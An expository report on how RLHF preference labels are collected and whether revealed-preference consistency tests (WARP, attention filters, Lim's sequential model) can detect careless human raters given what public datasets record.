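# Detecting Inattentive Raters in RLHF Preference Data: What Consistency Tests Across Repeated and Sequential Choices Can and Cannot Show

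## How preference labels are made and how raters fail to attend

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments about which outputs are better. Developers use it where nobody can write down in advance what a good output is, as with a tactful letter or a clear explanation. Raters do not always read the outputs they judge, and developers trying to find the careless judgments often have little evidence besides the judgments themselves. One approach, which comes from economics, is to look for contradictions among a person's judgments.

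### From a click to a reward score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to respond to users' questions. Then people compare that model's responses, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices by scoring each response. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same human choices.

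Suppose a user asks how to tell a close friend that he can't come to her wedding. Response A is long and warm. It offers a draft message, and its last paragraph advises him to invent a business trip as an excuse. Response B, in four plain sentences, advises him to tell her soon, say he is sorry, give the real reason, and suggest a dinner after the honeymoon. A rater, someone paid or asked to judge which response is better, sees the prompt with both responses beneath it and clicks on one. The record of that click is called a preference label. Suppose also that most people who read both responses to the end prefer B.

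Raters record their preferences in different ways. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two responses side by side and picked one of five answers, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gave its 16 raters only two buttons, so they could not mark a tie. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) had raters first score each response alone on qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then compare them. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Lambert writes that the most common practice is to discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won.

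The usual way to turn these wins into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives A the score $r_A$ and B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater chooses B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Say that B currently has a score of 2 and A a score of 1. The difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 0.73. Training compares this prediction with the label, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater in fact chose. A click on B costs 0.31 and a click on A costs 1.31. The training algorithm then shifts the scores to shrink the penalty, and a surprising label shifts them more. A click on A pulls the two scores together with a weight of 0.73, while a click on B pushes them apart with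 a weight of 0.27. These pulls cancel when 73 clicks in every 100 go to B, so the gap between the scores ends up measuring how lopsided the labels were. (A real dataset may hold a single label for a given pair, and the reward model has to generalize from similar pairs.)

The formula assumes that each response has some underlying strength and that the labels are, in Lambert's words, a "noisy reflection" of it. The noise could come from differences between people or from one person's wavering. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability as a share of the population. On this reading, 0.73 means that 73% of people prefer B and one rater's label is a draw from that population, even if each person is perfectly steady. But 0.73 could also describe one person who would choose B on 73 days out of 100. If that person's answers on two days were independent, they would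 differ 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27) without any carelessness. The reward model's formula is the same in both cases, but the difference matters a lot when looking for self-contradictions, which are a warning sign in a steady rater but ordinary in one who wavers.

In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the assumption is a fair approximation only if raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that persist over time, and use an interface that records those views without distorting them. They accept that many comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, especially those where one response is clearly better, but doubt that comparisons about values do. The wedding prompt partly calls for a comparison about values, because the choice depends on how bad a white lie is.

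### Who the raters are

Lambert, whose book carries a revision date of November 2026, calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods. He writes that the datasets for the most popular models come from professional workforces, usually through a specialist vendor. The buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches. His example of a smaller contract lasts about six weeks and costs around $500,000. He expects the buyer to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones because of poor quality.

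Laboratories' own documents confirm the outline but add little detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, briefly describes crowd workers, whom the company engages through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". An earlier card for the Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data from labeling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. Users of ordinary products can also be raters. ChatGPT, for example, has at times shown people two responses and asked which they preferred.

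AI models, rather than people, now judge many comparisons. Lambert says that nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. The discussion below covers the human data.

### Five sources of a bad or puzzling label

Liu and colleagues cite several studies that put noise above 20% in many preference datasets. That noise includes labels that went wrong for different reasons. If the developer of the wedding-advice model finds a label for A where it expected one for B, at least five kinds of rater could have produced it.

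A rater with three hundred comparisons to get through may glance at the screen and guess. Liu and colleagues point to exhaustion and lack of expertise, without assuming bad intent, and argue that unmonitored raters will drift toward random answers to save effort. In their model, a rater either judges a comparison carefully or flips a coin. Half of a guesser's labels on this pair therefore match the careful answer by luck, and a check of single labels will pass them. The guesses still distort the totals, even if nobody's opinion of the two responses changes. If 40 of 100 labels are coin flips and the other 60 split as before, B wins about 64 times instead of 73, and the gap between the scores shrinks from 1 to 0.57.

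Another rater liked the opening of A, skimmed the draft message and never reached the invented business trip. Such partial reading seems to be common with long texts. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* call committing to a preference after skimming the first few paragraphs a "common failure mode". They tell raters to note the query's requirements, read each report in full without comparing, reread the reports side by side, and only then choose. Lambert lists a related problem, prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response has an outsized effect on the choice. Partial reading is worse for the reward model than guessing. Guesses on a pair roughly cancel out, but skimmers all err toward the response with the better opening, so the reward model learns to favor good openings.

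A third kind of rater reacts to the frame, meaning some feature of the presentation that should have no bearing on which response is better. For example, she may choose response A because it is on the left, and would have chosen B if it had been there instead. She may still have read every word. In the classic demonstration, which Ghafouri and colleagues mention, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". If the interface shuffles the positions, a preference for the left side averages out and does about as much harm as guessing. Other framing effects don't average out. A rater who is drawn to headings and bullet points, for instance, will favor whichever model writes more of them.

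Some raters read both responses attentively and have no preference, but must pick one because the form has only two buttons. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, and they have found it often enough in opinion polls that Ghafouri and colleagues expect it among raters too. Non-attitudes are easy to confuse with guessing because both can produce labels that are effectively random, but a rater who guesses would have found a preference if she had read the responses. Paying or warning raters who have no preference would not help, but adding an "about the same" button might.

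The last rater consistently applied a different standard. She read A to the end, noticed the made-up trip and thought it was kind. To her, a helpful answer spares feelings and gives the user something ready to send. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that raters may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, so two people who seem to disagree about the responses may be answering different questions. She chose her label carefully, and whether it is bad depends on what the developer wanted. If the instructions asked for honest advice, they need rewriting. If they asked only for the better response, she has answered the question. She would choose A again tomorrow, and so would the man who read only the first paragraphs of A, so it is very hard to tell the two apart from their labels.

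The Bradley–Terry model does not represent any of the five separately. It applies the same formula to every label and treats whatever does not fit as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that if a rater picks one response over another in 75% of contexts, treating that as a weak preference and training on it can be defensible. But they object that the same percentage can also come from a rater who has no preference, or whose answers depend on the wording or the order on the page.

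Developers screen for carelessness. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because the response pair was incomplete, the rater had failed an attention check, or the rater's behavior looked abnormal in some other way. A common check is the golden question, a comparison with a known, clear answer hidden among the ordinary ones. Golden questions require comparisons on which every careful person agrees, and most of the comparisons that developers pay for don't meet that requirement. Liu and colleagues stress that there is typically no true label to check against when raters may legitimately prefer different things.

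### What an economist would look for

Economists have long studied a similar gap between what people choose and what they want. In the standard theory of revealed preference, a person who picks x when y is available shows that she prefers x. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) argue in *Revealed Attention* that this holds only if she considered y. Their example is someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there. She might have preferred an item on the second page, and her choice gives no evidence against that.

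The choice set is all the options presented to the chooser at one time, which for a rater means the responses on the screen. The consideration set is the ones the rater takes into account. An observer sees the choice set and the choice but not the consideration set, so the observer can't tell from a single label whether a rater who chose A preferred it to B or never looked at B.

Two or more choices can sometimes reveal inattention. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) requires that if a person chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y when x is available. Add a third response to the wedding prompt, C, which proposes sending an expensive gift and saying nothing. A rater picks A from A, B and C, then later picks B when shown only A and B. This violates WARP, so she can't have had a fixed ranking and weighed every response both times. Inattention would explain the reversal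 if she never got as far as B with three texts on the screen but did with two. *Choice and Attention Across Time* (Lim, 2022) builds a model on this kind of reversal by assuming that people always consider what they have chosen before. Under that assumption, the rater considered A when she later picked B, so the later choice shows her real preference.

The test is attractive for preference data because raters make many choices in sequence, the developer already stores them, and no answer key is needed. It also allows raters to differ, since it compares each person only with herself. However, no published study appears to have tried it on preference labels, and the fit is imperfect. In the economic models, an inattentive chooser overlooks a whole option, like the traveler in one of Lim's examples who has never heard of a holiday island. A rater knows there are two responses on the screen,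 but more often misses part of one, such as its last paragraph, and may even choose a response she has not finished reading.

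## A model of limited attention in sequences of choices

Choices alone, however many are collected, can't separate preference from inattention. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that one could always claim a person picks each option because she ignores everything else, in which case her choices give no evidence about her preferences. Even if her choices are consistent in the sense of satisfying the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), she may have weighed every option or seen only the ones she picked. An economist has to make some assumption about how attention works to distinguish these cases.

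### What happens when an option disappears

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that when a person is not considering an option, taking it away leaves everything she does consider in place. If Γ(S) is her consideration set when the choice set is S, the assumption is

$$y \notin \Gamma(S) \;\Rightarrow\; \Gamma(S \setminus \{y\}) = \Gamma(S)$$

They call any Γ with this property an attention filter. The property is fairly mild. It holds for a shopper who doesn't notice that a laptop has sold out because she had never heard of it, and for one who looks only at the three most advertised laptops and so doesn't react when the tenth most advertised disappears. It even holds for someone who works out in advance which laptops are worth the effort of inspecting, because losing one she had already ruled out gives her no reason to inspect any others.

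Suppose she picks x from S but picks something else once y is removed. If her consideration set had stayed the same, she would have picked x again. So the set changed, which means she was considering y. Since she still picked x from S, she prefers x to y.

The rater in the wedding example chose A (the white lie) when shown all three responses, but B (the honest advice) when shown only A and B. Removing C (the expensive gift) changed her choice, so she had considered C and prefers A to it. But the method cannot determine whether she prefers A or B, which is what the developer wants to know. She may prefer B and have overlooked it among three responses, or prefer A and have overlooked it when there were only two. The second explanation is odd, but an attention filter allows it.

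Observing choices from more sets narrows down the possible preferences, though not always by much. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a person picks x from {x, y, z}, x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. The three pairwise choices form a cycle. She may rank the options z, x, y from best to worst and overlook z in {x, y, z} and {y, z}, or she may rank them x, y, z and overlook x in {x, z}. The method counts a preference as revealed only if every combination of ranking and attention filter that fits the choices agrees on it. The choices therefore reveal that she prefers x to y, but not where z ranks.

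The method can imply a preference that contradicts a direct choice. The same paper describes a supermarket with four products and a customer who only ever visits the first aisle. The shop puts y and z in that aisle whenever it has them, and the boxes of x and y are too big to share an aisle. With everything in stock, the customer picks z. When y sells out, x takes its place and she picks x. When z sells out too, t moves up and she picks t. Her choice changed from z when y sold out, so she prefers z to y. It changed from x when z sold out, so she prefers x to z, and therefore x to y. Yet if the shop stocks only x and y, she picks y, because x is in the second aisle. She never picks x when y is in stock, so a reward model trained on her choices between the two would wrongly rank y above x.

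This takes a lot of data, because the observer needs many pairs of choices, one from a set and one from the same set minus one option. Four options make 11 choice sets with at least two members. Ten options make 1,013, as Freer and Nosratabadi (2023) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*. Each choice must also be unaffected by earlier ones. The argument compares what a person would pick from S with what she would pick from S without y, and having already seen one of those sets may change what she notices.

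Each requirement can be avoided. Wei (2024), in *Random Attention Span*, uses how long people take to decide instead of varied choice sets, and tries the method on lottery choices made by workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labor marketplace. Lim keeps the varied choice sets and makes use of the experience.

### How earlier choices enter

Lim illustrates the assumption about past choices with tablets. An iPad owner may never have looked at the rival Surface Go. But if she switched from a Surface Go to the iPad, she knew about both and probably prefers the iPad. The model built on this idea goes back to a chapter of Lim's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Decision Theory* (2020).

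In the March 2023 version of the paper, a person has a utility function u, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options she likes better. She also has a default attention function Γ, which gives the options she would consider in each choice set if she had no history. Her history h is the list of choice sets she has faced so far, and **c**(h) is the collection of options she picked from them. When she faces S, she picks

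$$\underset{x \,\in\, \Gamma(S)\,\cup\,(\mathbf{c}(h)\,\cap\, S)}{\arg\max}\; u(x)$$

She considers the options in S that she would notice anyway, plus any others in S that she has picked before, and chooses the best. Both u and Γ stay fixed as her list of past choices grows. The only requirement on Γ is that she notices at least one option in every set, so it need not be an attention filter.

Lim works with idealized data on what a person would choose in every possible sequence of choice sets. Nobody could collect these data, since each person lives through only one sequence. Lim also assumes that people do not choose with later choice sets in mind, which excludes someone assembling a bundle, such as a person who picks a tent now because she expects to pick a sleeping bag next. Raters seem unlikely to break this assumption unless they aim for a balanced mix of answers.

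### Three conditions on choices

Nobody can observe u or Γ, so Lim also describes the model by three axioms, which are conditions on choices alone. Here $c_i$ is the option a person picks from $S_i$, the i-th choice set in a sequence. The option she would pick from S immediately after history h is $\tilde c(h)(S)$, and the option she would pick with no history is $c_0(S)$.

Weak Stability limits how often she can change her mind. For any three positions h < i < j in a sequence,

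$$c_h = x,\quad c_i = y,\quad x \in S_i,\quad y \in S_j \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; c_j \neq x$$

Under the axiom, once a decision maker has picked y over an x she had picked before, she never picks x again when y is available. She may flip from x to y, but may not "flip-flop" back to x. The model implies this because she keeps considering any option she has chosen, whenever it is available. She therefore considered x when she picked y, so y must be better, and she will consider y in every later choice that includes it. Without the condition that she picked x earlier, the axiom would be WARP applied within a sequence and would forbid even a single flip.

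Past Dependence limits what one more experience can do. Suppose that after history h she faces S and then T. Her choice from T must satisfy

$$\tilde c(h, S)(T) \in \{\,\tilde c(h)(T),\; \tilde c(h)(S)\,\}$$

In the model, facing S adds at most one option to those a rater considers when she next chooses from T, namely the one she picked from S. She therefore picks from T either what she would have picked anyway or the option she just picked from S. If she would otherwise have picked x, having just chosen y can switch her to y but not to a third option z.

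Default Attention takes slightly more setting up, because it relies on a definition of revealed preference. Say that x P y if she picks x from a set containing y after having picked y in the past. Say the same if she picks x from a set from which she would have picked y with no history. In both cases she must have been considering y when she picked x, so x is better. The axiom is then

$$c_0(S)\; P\; y \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{she never picks } y \text{ from } S, \text{ whatever her history}$$

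Her default choice from S always has her attention when S comes up. If that choice is better than y, then y can't win.

Lim proves that a person's choices satisfy all three conditions if and only if some u and some Γ reproduce them through the rule above. The reasons just given show that choices made by the rule satisfy the conditions. The proof of the converse is longer, although it needs sequences of only four choices.

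Default Attention is the condition that raters seem most likely to break. It excludes a person who notices different things each time she faces the same choice set. A rater who always skips responses without headings could fit the model, because her default is stable. The model could not accommodate a rater who reads carefully before lunch and only glances at the screen afterwards, and she is closer to the kind of rater that developers worry about.

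### Counterfactual and realised violations

A counterfactual violation is a WARP violation between choices that a person would make from different choice sets at the same moment. After a given history, she would pick x from S and y from T, even though both sets contain both options. She will face only one of these sets next, so researchers cannot observe the violation in her choices alone, but they can detect such violations across people by giving S to one group and T to a similar group. A realised violation occurs between two choices that the same person actually made, one after the other. In a March 2024 abstract, Lim attributes counterfactual violations to inattention and treats realised ones as evidence of preference.

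Suppose a person with no history of choices would pick x from {x, y, z} but y from {x, y}. This is the wedding reversal, with x for A, y for B and z for C. She has not yet made either choice, so the violation is only counterfactual.

Suppose she first picks x from {x, y, z} and then faces {x, y}. She considers x because she has just chosen it, and y because it is her default choice from this set. She picks the better of the two.

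If the order is reversed, she first faces {x, y} and picks y. When she then faces {x, y, z}, she considers y because she has chosen it before and x because it is her default choice. She may not notice z, but if she does, she must rank it below x, or x would not have been her default. So her second choice is the better of x and y, as it was in the original order.

Given her default choices, four patterns are conceivable:

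| Pattern | {x, y, z}, then {x, y} | {x, y}, then {x, y, z} | Possible in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders end on y | x, then y | y, then y | Yes, if y is better |
| Both orders end on x | x, then x | y, then x | Yes, if x is better |
| Sticky choice | x, then x | y, then y | No |
| History-independent choice | x, then y | y, then x | No |

Under sticky choice, the rater repeats whatever she picked first. With both options in view, she would pick x over y in one order and y over x in the other, so she would have to prefer each to the other. Under history-independent choice, she picks from each set as though she had never seen the other set, which leads to the same contradiction with the orders swapped.

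When a violation does occur, a developer could therefore keep the second label and distrust the first, provided the rater had her earlier choice in mind when she made the later one.

However, a realised violation appears in only one of the two orders. If y is better, the person contradicts herself when the larger set comes first. When the smaller set comes first, she picks y both times, and an observer sees nothing wrong. Lim proves that, within the model, if a person's choices differ at all from those she would make with full attention, some possible sequence would produce a realised violation. But a developer sees only one sequence per rater, and that sequence may not contain a violation.

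For the same reason, one person's two choices can't confirm that she fits the model. If she picks x both times, both orders may end on x, or she may be sticky. If she picks x and then y, both orders may end on y, or her choices may not depend on history. In the second case, showing her {x, y, z} again as a third choice would help, because a history-independent chooser would go back to x and break Weak Stability. Alternating between these two sets would never expose a sticky chooser, because she would keep picking x, as would a person who prefers x. To detect stickiness, a researcher would have to give the two orders to different groups of people and compare their final choices.

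A reversal also need not come from inattention. Another chapter of Lim's thesis, written with Silvio Ravaioli, reports an experiment in which 55 participants chose between a safer and a riskier lottery, and also chose from the same two lotteries with a third added. Depending on the kind of lottery added, 18% to 23% of the paired choices violated WARP. When the third lottery was very safe, 69% to 75% of those violations went from the riskier lottery to the safer one. When it was very risky, the violations split evenly between the two directions. Lim and Ravaioli explain this by preferences that shift with the available options, so that people become more cautious when one option is very safe. Oversight seems a less natural explanation for such a one-sided pattern, since participants had only three short lotteries to look at. A rater could likewise read all three wedding responses and find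 that the expensive gift makes the white lie look better.

### An inattentive person with orderly choices

Inattention can occur without producing any counterfactual violations, so a developer may not detect it by giving different choice sets to similar groups of raters. Lim constructs an example with three options and a person whose true ranking is z, then y, then x. By default she considers only x whenever x is present, and only y when the set is {y, z}. She could be a rater who looks only at the flashiest response on the screen, in a case where flashier responses are worse.

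| Choice set | Considers by default | Picks with no history | Picks after choosing y from {y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | x | y |
| {x, z} | x | x | x |
| {y, z} | y | y | y |
| {x, y, z} | x | x | y |

With no history, she chooses like a perfectly attentive person who ranks the options x, y, z, the reverse of her true ranking. After she has picked y once, she chooses like a perfectly attentive person who ranks them y, x, z. Other histories lead to one of these two columns, and neither contains a WARP violation, so she never commits a counterfactual violation. She also never picks z, her favorite, because she doesn't notice z by default and has no earlier choice of z to draw her attention to it.

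If she faces {x, y}, then {y, z}, then {x, y} again, she picks x, y and y. Her answer to {x, y} changes, which is evidence of limited attention, and the later answer is right. But if she faces {x, y} three times with nothing in between, she picks x every time, because nothing has brought y to her attention. No one in the model switches just because the same choice set comes back. A person switches only because something she chose from another set has joined the options she considers. An inattentive rater of this kind would therefore pass a test that only repeated each comparison.

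Lim also works out when counterfactual violations arise later in a sequence for a person whose default choices look consistent at the start. They require three options, each of which she picks in some circumstances, that her default choices rank z, x, y but she truly ranks x, y, z. Suppose that by default she considers only z when z is present, and that she has already picked y from some other set. From {x, y, z}, she considers y and z and picks y. From {x, y}, she would notice x and pick it. This counterfactual violation arises because her default choices put z first instead of last while keeping x above y. When her default choices reverse the whole ranking, as with the flashy responses, this violation does not arise.

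### Why the model gives no attentiveness score

If the model holds, a person's choices across all sequences determine how she ranks any two options that she sometimes picks. Lim shows that when the number of options is finite, a single sequence is enough to reveal this ranking, but the right sequence depends on the person. Using the same sequence for everybody can still recover each person's ranking of all the options except, at worst, one.

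Attention is a different matter. Imagine two raters who always pick the better response. One of them reads everything. The other looks at a single response in each set, which by luck is always the best one there. They make the same choices in every possible sequence, so no test based on choices can tell them apart. More generally, Lim proves that default attention can be anything between two bounds:

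$$\{c_0(S)\} \;\subseteq\; \Gamma(S) \;\subseteq\; \Gamma^{+}(S)$$

The lower bound contains only the person's default choice. The upper bound, Γ⁺(S), contains that choice, any option in S that she has revealed to be worse than it by switching, and any option that she never picks. Adding or removing such options does not change what she chooses.

In the example with the flashy responses, her default choice from {x, y, z} is x, but in other sequences she switches from x to y. She therefore does not consider y by default in {x, y, z}, since otherwise she would pick it. She never picks z, and her choices are consistent both with overlooking it, as the example stipulates, and with considering it and ranking it last.

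The model can therefore show, for example, that a rater missed response y in a particular set. It can't estimate her attention rate, meaning the share of comparisons she judges with care, or rank raters from careful to careless. Two raters with no revealed oversights may still differ in how carefully they judge. An oversight is revealed only when the rater later corrects it, so a rater who meets more overlapping choice sets has more chances to reveal her oversights. A count of them would depend partly on the order in which she received her tasks.

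### How much the models can rule out

Limited-attention models fit so many choices that a good fit is weak evidence of inattention. Carpentiere and Petralia's *Limited attention and models of choice* shows that many other models of choice are special cases of the attention-filter model. Choices that fit it may therefore come from people who are not overlooking options.

Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, tested the attention-filter model in two online experiments in which members of a knitting website chose among four dress designs or five ponchos. Most people chose consistently. The model fitted 91.5% of the 82 people who chose inconsistently among the dresses and all 167 who did so among the ponchos. But it also fitted 37% of simulated people who chose dresses at random and all of those who chose ponchos at random. An attention filter connects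 each set of options to the sets with one option fewer. The poncho experiment included no sets of three, so the model put almost no restrictions on how choices from four ponchos related to choices from two.

Even when the model fits a person's choices, it may not narrow down their preferences. Among the people whose choices it fit in the dress experiment, Akgün and Gerasimou found an average of 1,932 combinations of ranking and attention filter per person that would explain the choices. The average fell to 8 when they kept only the combinations in which the person paid as much attention as possible. When they instead assumed that the same people had considered every option and made a slip or two, they usually found a single ranking. A developer who wants to know which response a rater prefers may therefore learn more by assuming occasional slips than by using a model that fits every choice.

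Freer and Nosratabadi reached a similar result with 113 students in Japan, who chose among payment schedules in 20 sets of two to eight options. Every student passed the test for limited attention, but so did 96% of simulated random choosers, and the researchers could not infer any preferences from the model for 63% of the students. They then added the assumption that people always consider at least two options. With this assumption, 99% of the students and 46% of the random choosers passed, and the researchers could infer at least five of a possible 45 preferences for every student. The assumption doesn't help with ordinary preference labels, because raters see only two responses. Assuming that they consider both would rule out the inattention a developer is trying to detect.

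These experiments tested the attention-filter model, not Lim's. Lim's model is looser in one way and stricter in another. It doesn't restrict what people choose before they have a history, but it does restrict their later choices. Suppose a rater who is guessing sees x and y together several times, in sets that may contain other responses, and each time picks one of the two by flipping a coin. She violates Weak Stability only if she switches between them more than once, so with two meetings she always passes. With three meetings, six of the eight possible patterns contain at most one switch, so she passes 75% of the time. She passes 50% of the time with four meetings and 31% with five.

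A careful rater who wavers flip-flops only a little less often than one who guesses. If she reads both responses every time but has a 73% chance of choosing y, she will flip-flop over three viewings about 20% of the time (0.73 × 0.27), compared with 25% for the guesser. Neither rater fits the model, because it assumes fixed preferences and a fixed default attention. A flip-flop shows that a rater does not fit the model, but not whether she was guessing, wavering or noticing different things on different days.

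## What the tests require and what preference datasets record

A developer can detect a rater flip-flopping between two responses only if the rater has chosen at least three times from sets containing both and the dataset records the order of those choices. Few preference datasets meet either condition. Developers collect comparisons to train reward models, so those with a fixed budget have a reason to buy labels for new prompts instead of asking the same raters to judge old ones again.

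### What each test needs

| Test | What one rater must judge | Rater identity | Order of labels | Sets of different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated comparison | The same pair twice | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Cycle | x with y, y with z, and x with z, separately | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Reversal between sets | {x, y} and {x, y, z} | Needed | Needed to decide which label to keep | Needed |
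| Flip-flop | x and y together, at least three times | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Change in shares | One set only; some raters see {x, y} and others {x, y, z} | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Every test except the change in shares checks for contradictions within one person's labels, so the dataset must show which labels came from the same rater. A random ID for each rater is enough.

Two different pairs share at most one response, so if every choice set is a pair, a rater can violate WARP only when the same pair comes back. To violate WARP in Lim's model, a rater who overlooks B when it appears beside A must also pick B from a pair without A before A and B return.

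Ghafouri and colleagues list similar requirements for their own checks. Testing whether an opinion lasts requires repeating items in different sessions, and testing for order effects requires randomized presentation. Finding raters who understand "helpful" differently requires data about the raters and several items that measure the same quality.

### What public datasets record

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit whether stress changes raters' judgments and describes the data outside researchers usually have. An RLHF dataset typically contains prompts, responses and labels. It often has timestamps but may not identify the raters. It usually lacks records of time on task and breaks, and it often lacks detailed logs of who received which task. Without rater identities, timestamps give the order of the whole dataset but not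 any one person's sequence of choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues chose two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, because they could match similar prompts rated by the same person. In PRISM they found 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges in which one person had scored both exchanges. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100, and none rated the same prompt twice. They write that in more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output again.

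The largest collections can be the least useful for these tests. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) pools 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. One of its sources, SHP-2, draws on forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, where nobody was asked to compare two answers. Its labels rest on the assumption that readers prefer answer A to answer B if A appeared later and still has the higher score. Each label combines the votes of unidentified readers, so there is no individual rater whose consistency a developer could check. Another source holds 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' responses.

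*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset with larger choice sets, in which raters choose among four responses. If a field is unchecked in the table below, the dataset may or may not include it.

| Dataset | What a label records | Links one rater's labels | Repeats or overlapping sets for one rater | Responses per choice set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
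| PRISM | A score for a response | Yes | Some exact repeats | Unchecked |
| PluriHarms | A harm score for a prompt | Yes | No exact repeats | None, only prompts |
| SHP-2 | Votes by forum users | No | No | Pairs inferred from votes |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | A choice between responses | Unchecked | Unchecked | Two |
| Community Alignment | A choice among responses | Unchecked | Unchecked | Four |
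| HH-RLHF, OpenAI's summarization comparisons, HelpSteer | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

### Why most data cannot contain a violation

A rater usually sees each response only once, paired with one other. Her choices therefore can't contradict each other, so a search for violations would find none whether she read carefully or flipped a coin every time.

Some datasets contain several pairs with the same response, but those pairs come from a single judgment. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. If a rater puts the nine in a random order without reading them, all 36 pairs agree with that order. They can't contain a cycle, so a test for cycles can't detect her carelessness. If she instead flipped a coin for each pair, the 36 results would fit some ranking only about once in 190,000 attempts (9! rankings out of 2³⁶ possible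 patterns), so the test would almost always detect it.

As with rankings, any pairs that a developer derives from a single set of scores will be consistent. If a rater gives A 80 points, B 60 and C 40, the pairs will put A above B, B above C and A above C. The SHP-2 rule can't produce a cycle from such a set either, because a cycle would require an answer to be both later and higher-scored than itself.

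Choosing a single winner from a larger set has the same effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, expanded 3,144 four-way choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 pairs, three for each choice. The chosen response wins all three of its pairs, and the rejected responses are never compared with each other. A cycle requires every response in it to lose at least once, so the three pairs cannot form one. A developer who received only the pairs, without a record of which came from the same judgment, could mistake the absence of cycles for evidence of a consistent rater.

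Overlapping pairs don't show whether a rater contradicts herself if different people judge them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts with four responses each and buys a label for all six pairs of every prompt. That makes 60,000 labels and 40,000 triples of responses in which a cycle could appear. If the vendor sends each pair to one of 100 raters at random, the chance that a single rater gets all three pairs of a triple is 1 in 10,000, so only about four triples could be used to test a rater's consistency. A guesser produces a cycle a quarter of the time, so even if all 100 raters guessed, the developer should expect to find about one cycle. Sending the six pairs of each prompt to the same rater, as separate tasks, would make all 40,000 triples usable without buying more labels.

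Experiments that give each person overlapping sets find many violations. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) tracked several rules of consistent choice for each participant. One rule, contraction consistency, says that someone who picks x from a large set must also pick x from any smaller set that contains it. In their last 15 decisions, 101 participants, a third of the total, still broke this rule, although that share had fallen by 29 percentage points since the first round. If a preference dataset contains no violations, the reason is more likely to be how the developer assigned the comparisons than unusually careful reading by the raters.

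### Two careful raters who look like one careless rater

Counterfactual violations are inconsistencies between the choices a person would make from different sets at the same moment. Better record-keeping can't make them observable in one person because, as Lim points out, nobody can go back and face the second set with the same history. Even a week later, the first choice is part of that history. A researcher has to use another person's choice from the second set instead.

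Suppose Maria and David both read the wedding responses carefully. Maria ranks the white lie (A) first, the honest advice (B) second and the expensive gift (C) last. David ranks B first, then A, then C. The developer shows all three responses to Maria, who picks A, and only A and B to David, who picks B. Maria would pick A and David would pick B whether or not C was shown.

If the dataset doesn't identify raters, these two labels look as if one person picked A from {A, B, C} and then B from {A, B}. Lim's model attributes this reversal to inattention. A developer who followed the model and kept only the later label would throw out Maria's opinion as a mistake.

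Careful raters would often disagree with each other. In a population where 73% of people prefer B to A, 27% prefer A to B, and everyone ranks C last, two people drawn at random disagree about A and B 39% of the time. Three careful raters can also produce a cycle. If their rankings are A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, and each judges one pair, the labels may put A above B, B above C and C above A.

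### What a group's choices can reveal

A developer can still learn something by randomly assigning raters to two groups, showing one group {A, B} and the other {A, B, C}, and comparing the share that picks A. Anyone with a fixed ranking who considers everything and picks A from the three must rank A above B, so she would also pick A from the pair. For a population of such people,

$$P(A \mid \{A,B,C\}) \;\le\; P(A \mid \{A,B\})$$

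Economists call this condition regularity. It allows raters' tastes to differ in any way, so if adding C raises A's share, no mixture of fully attentive raters with fixed preferences can explain the rise.

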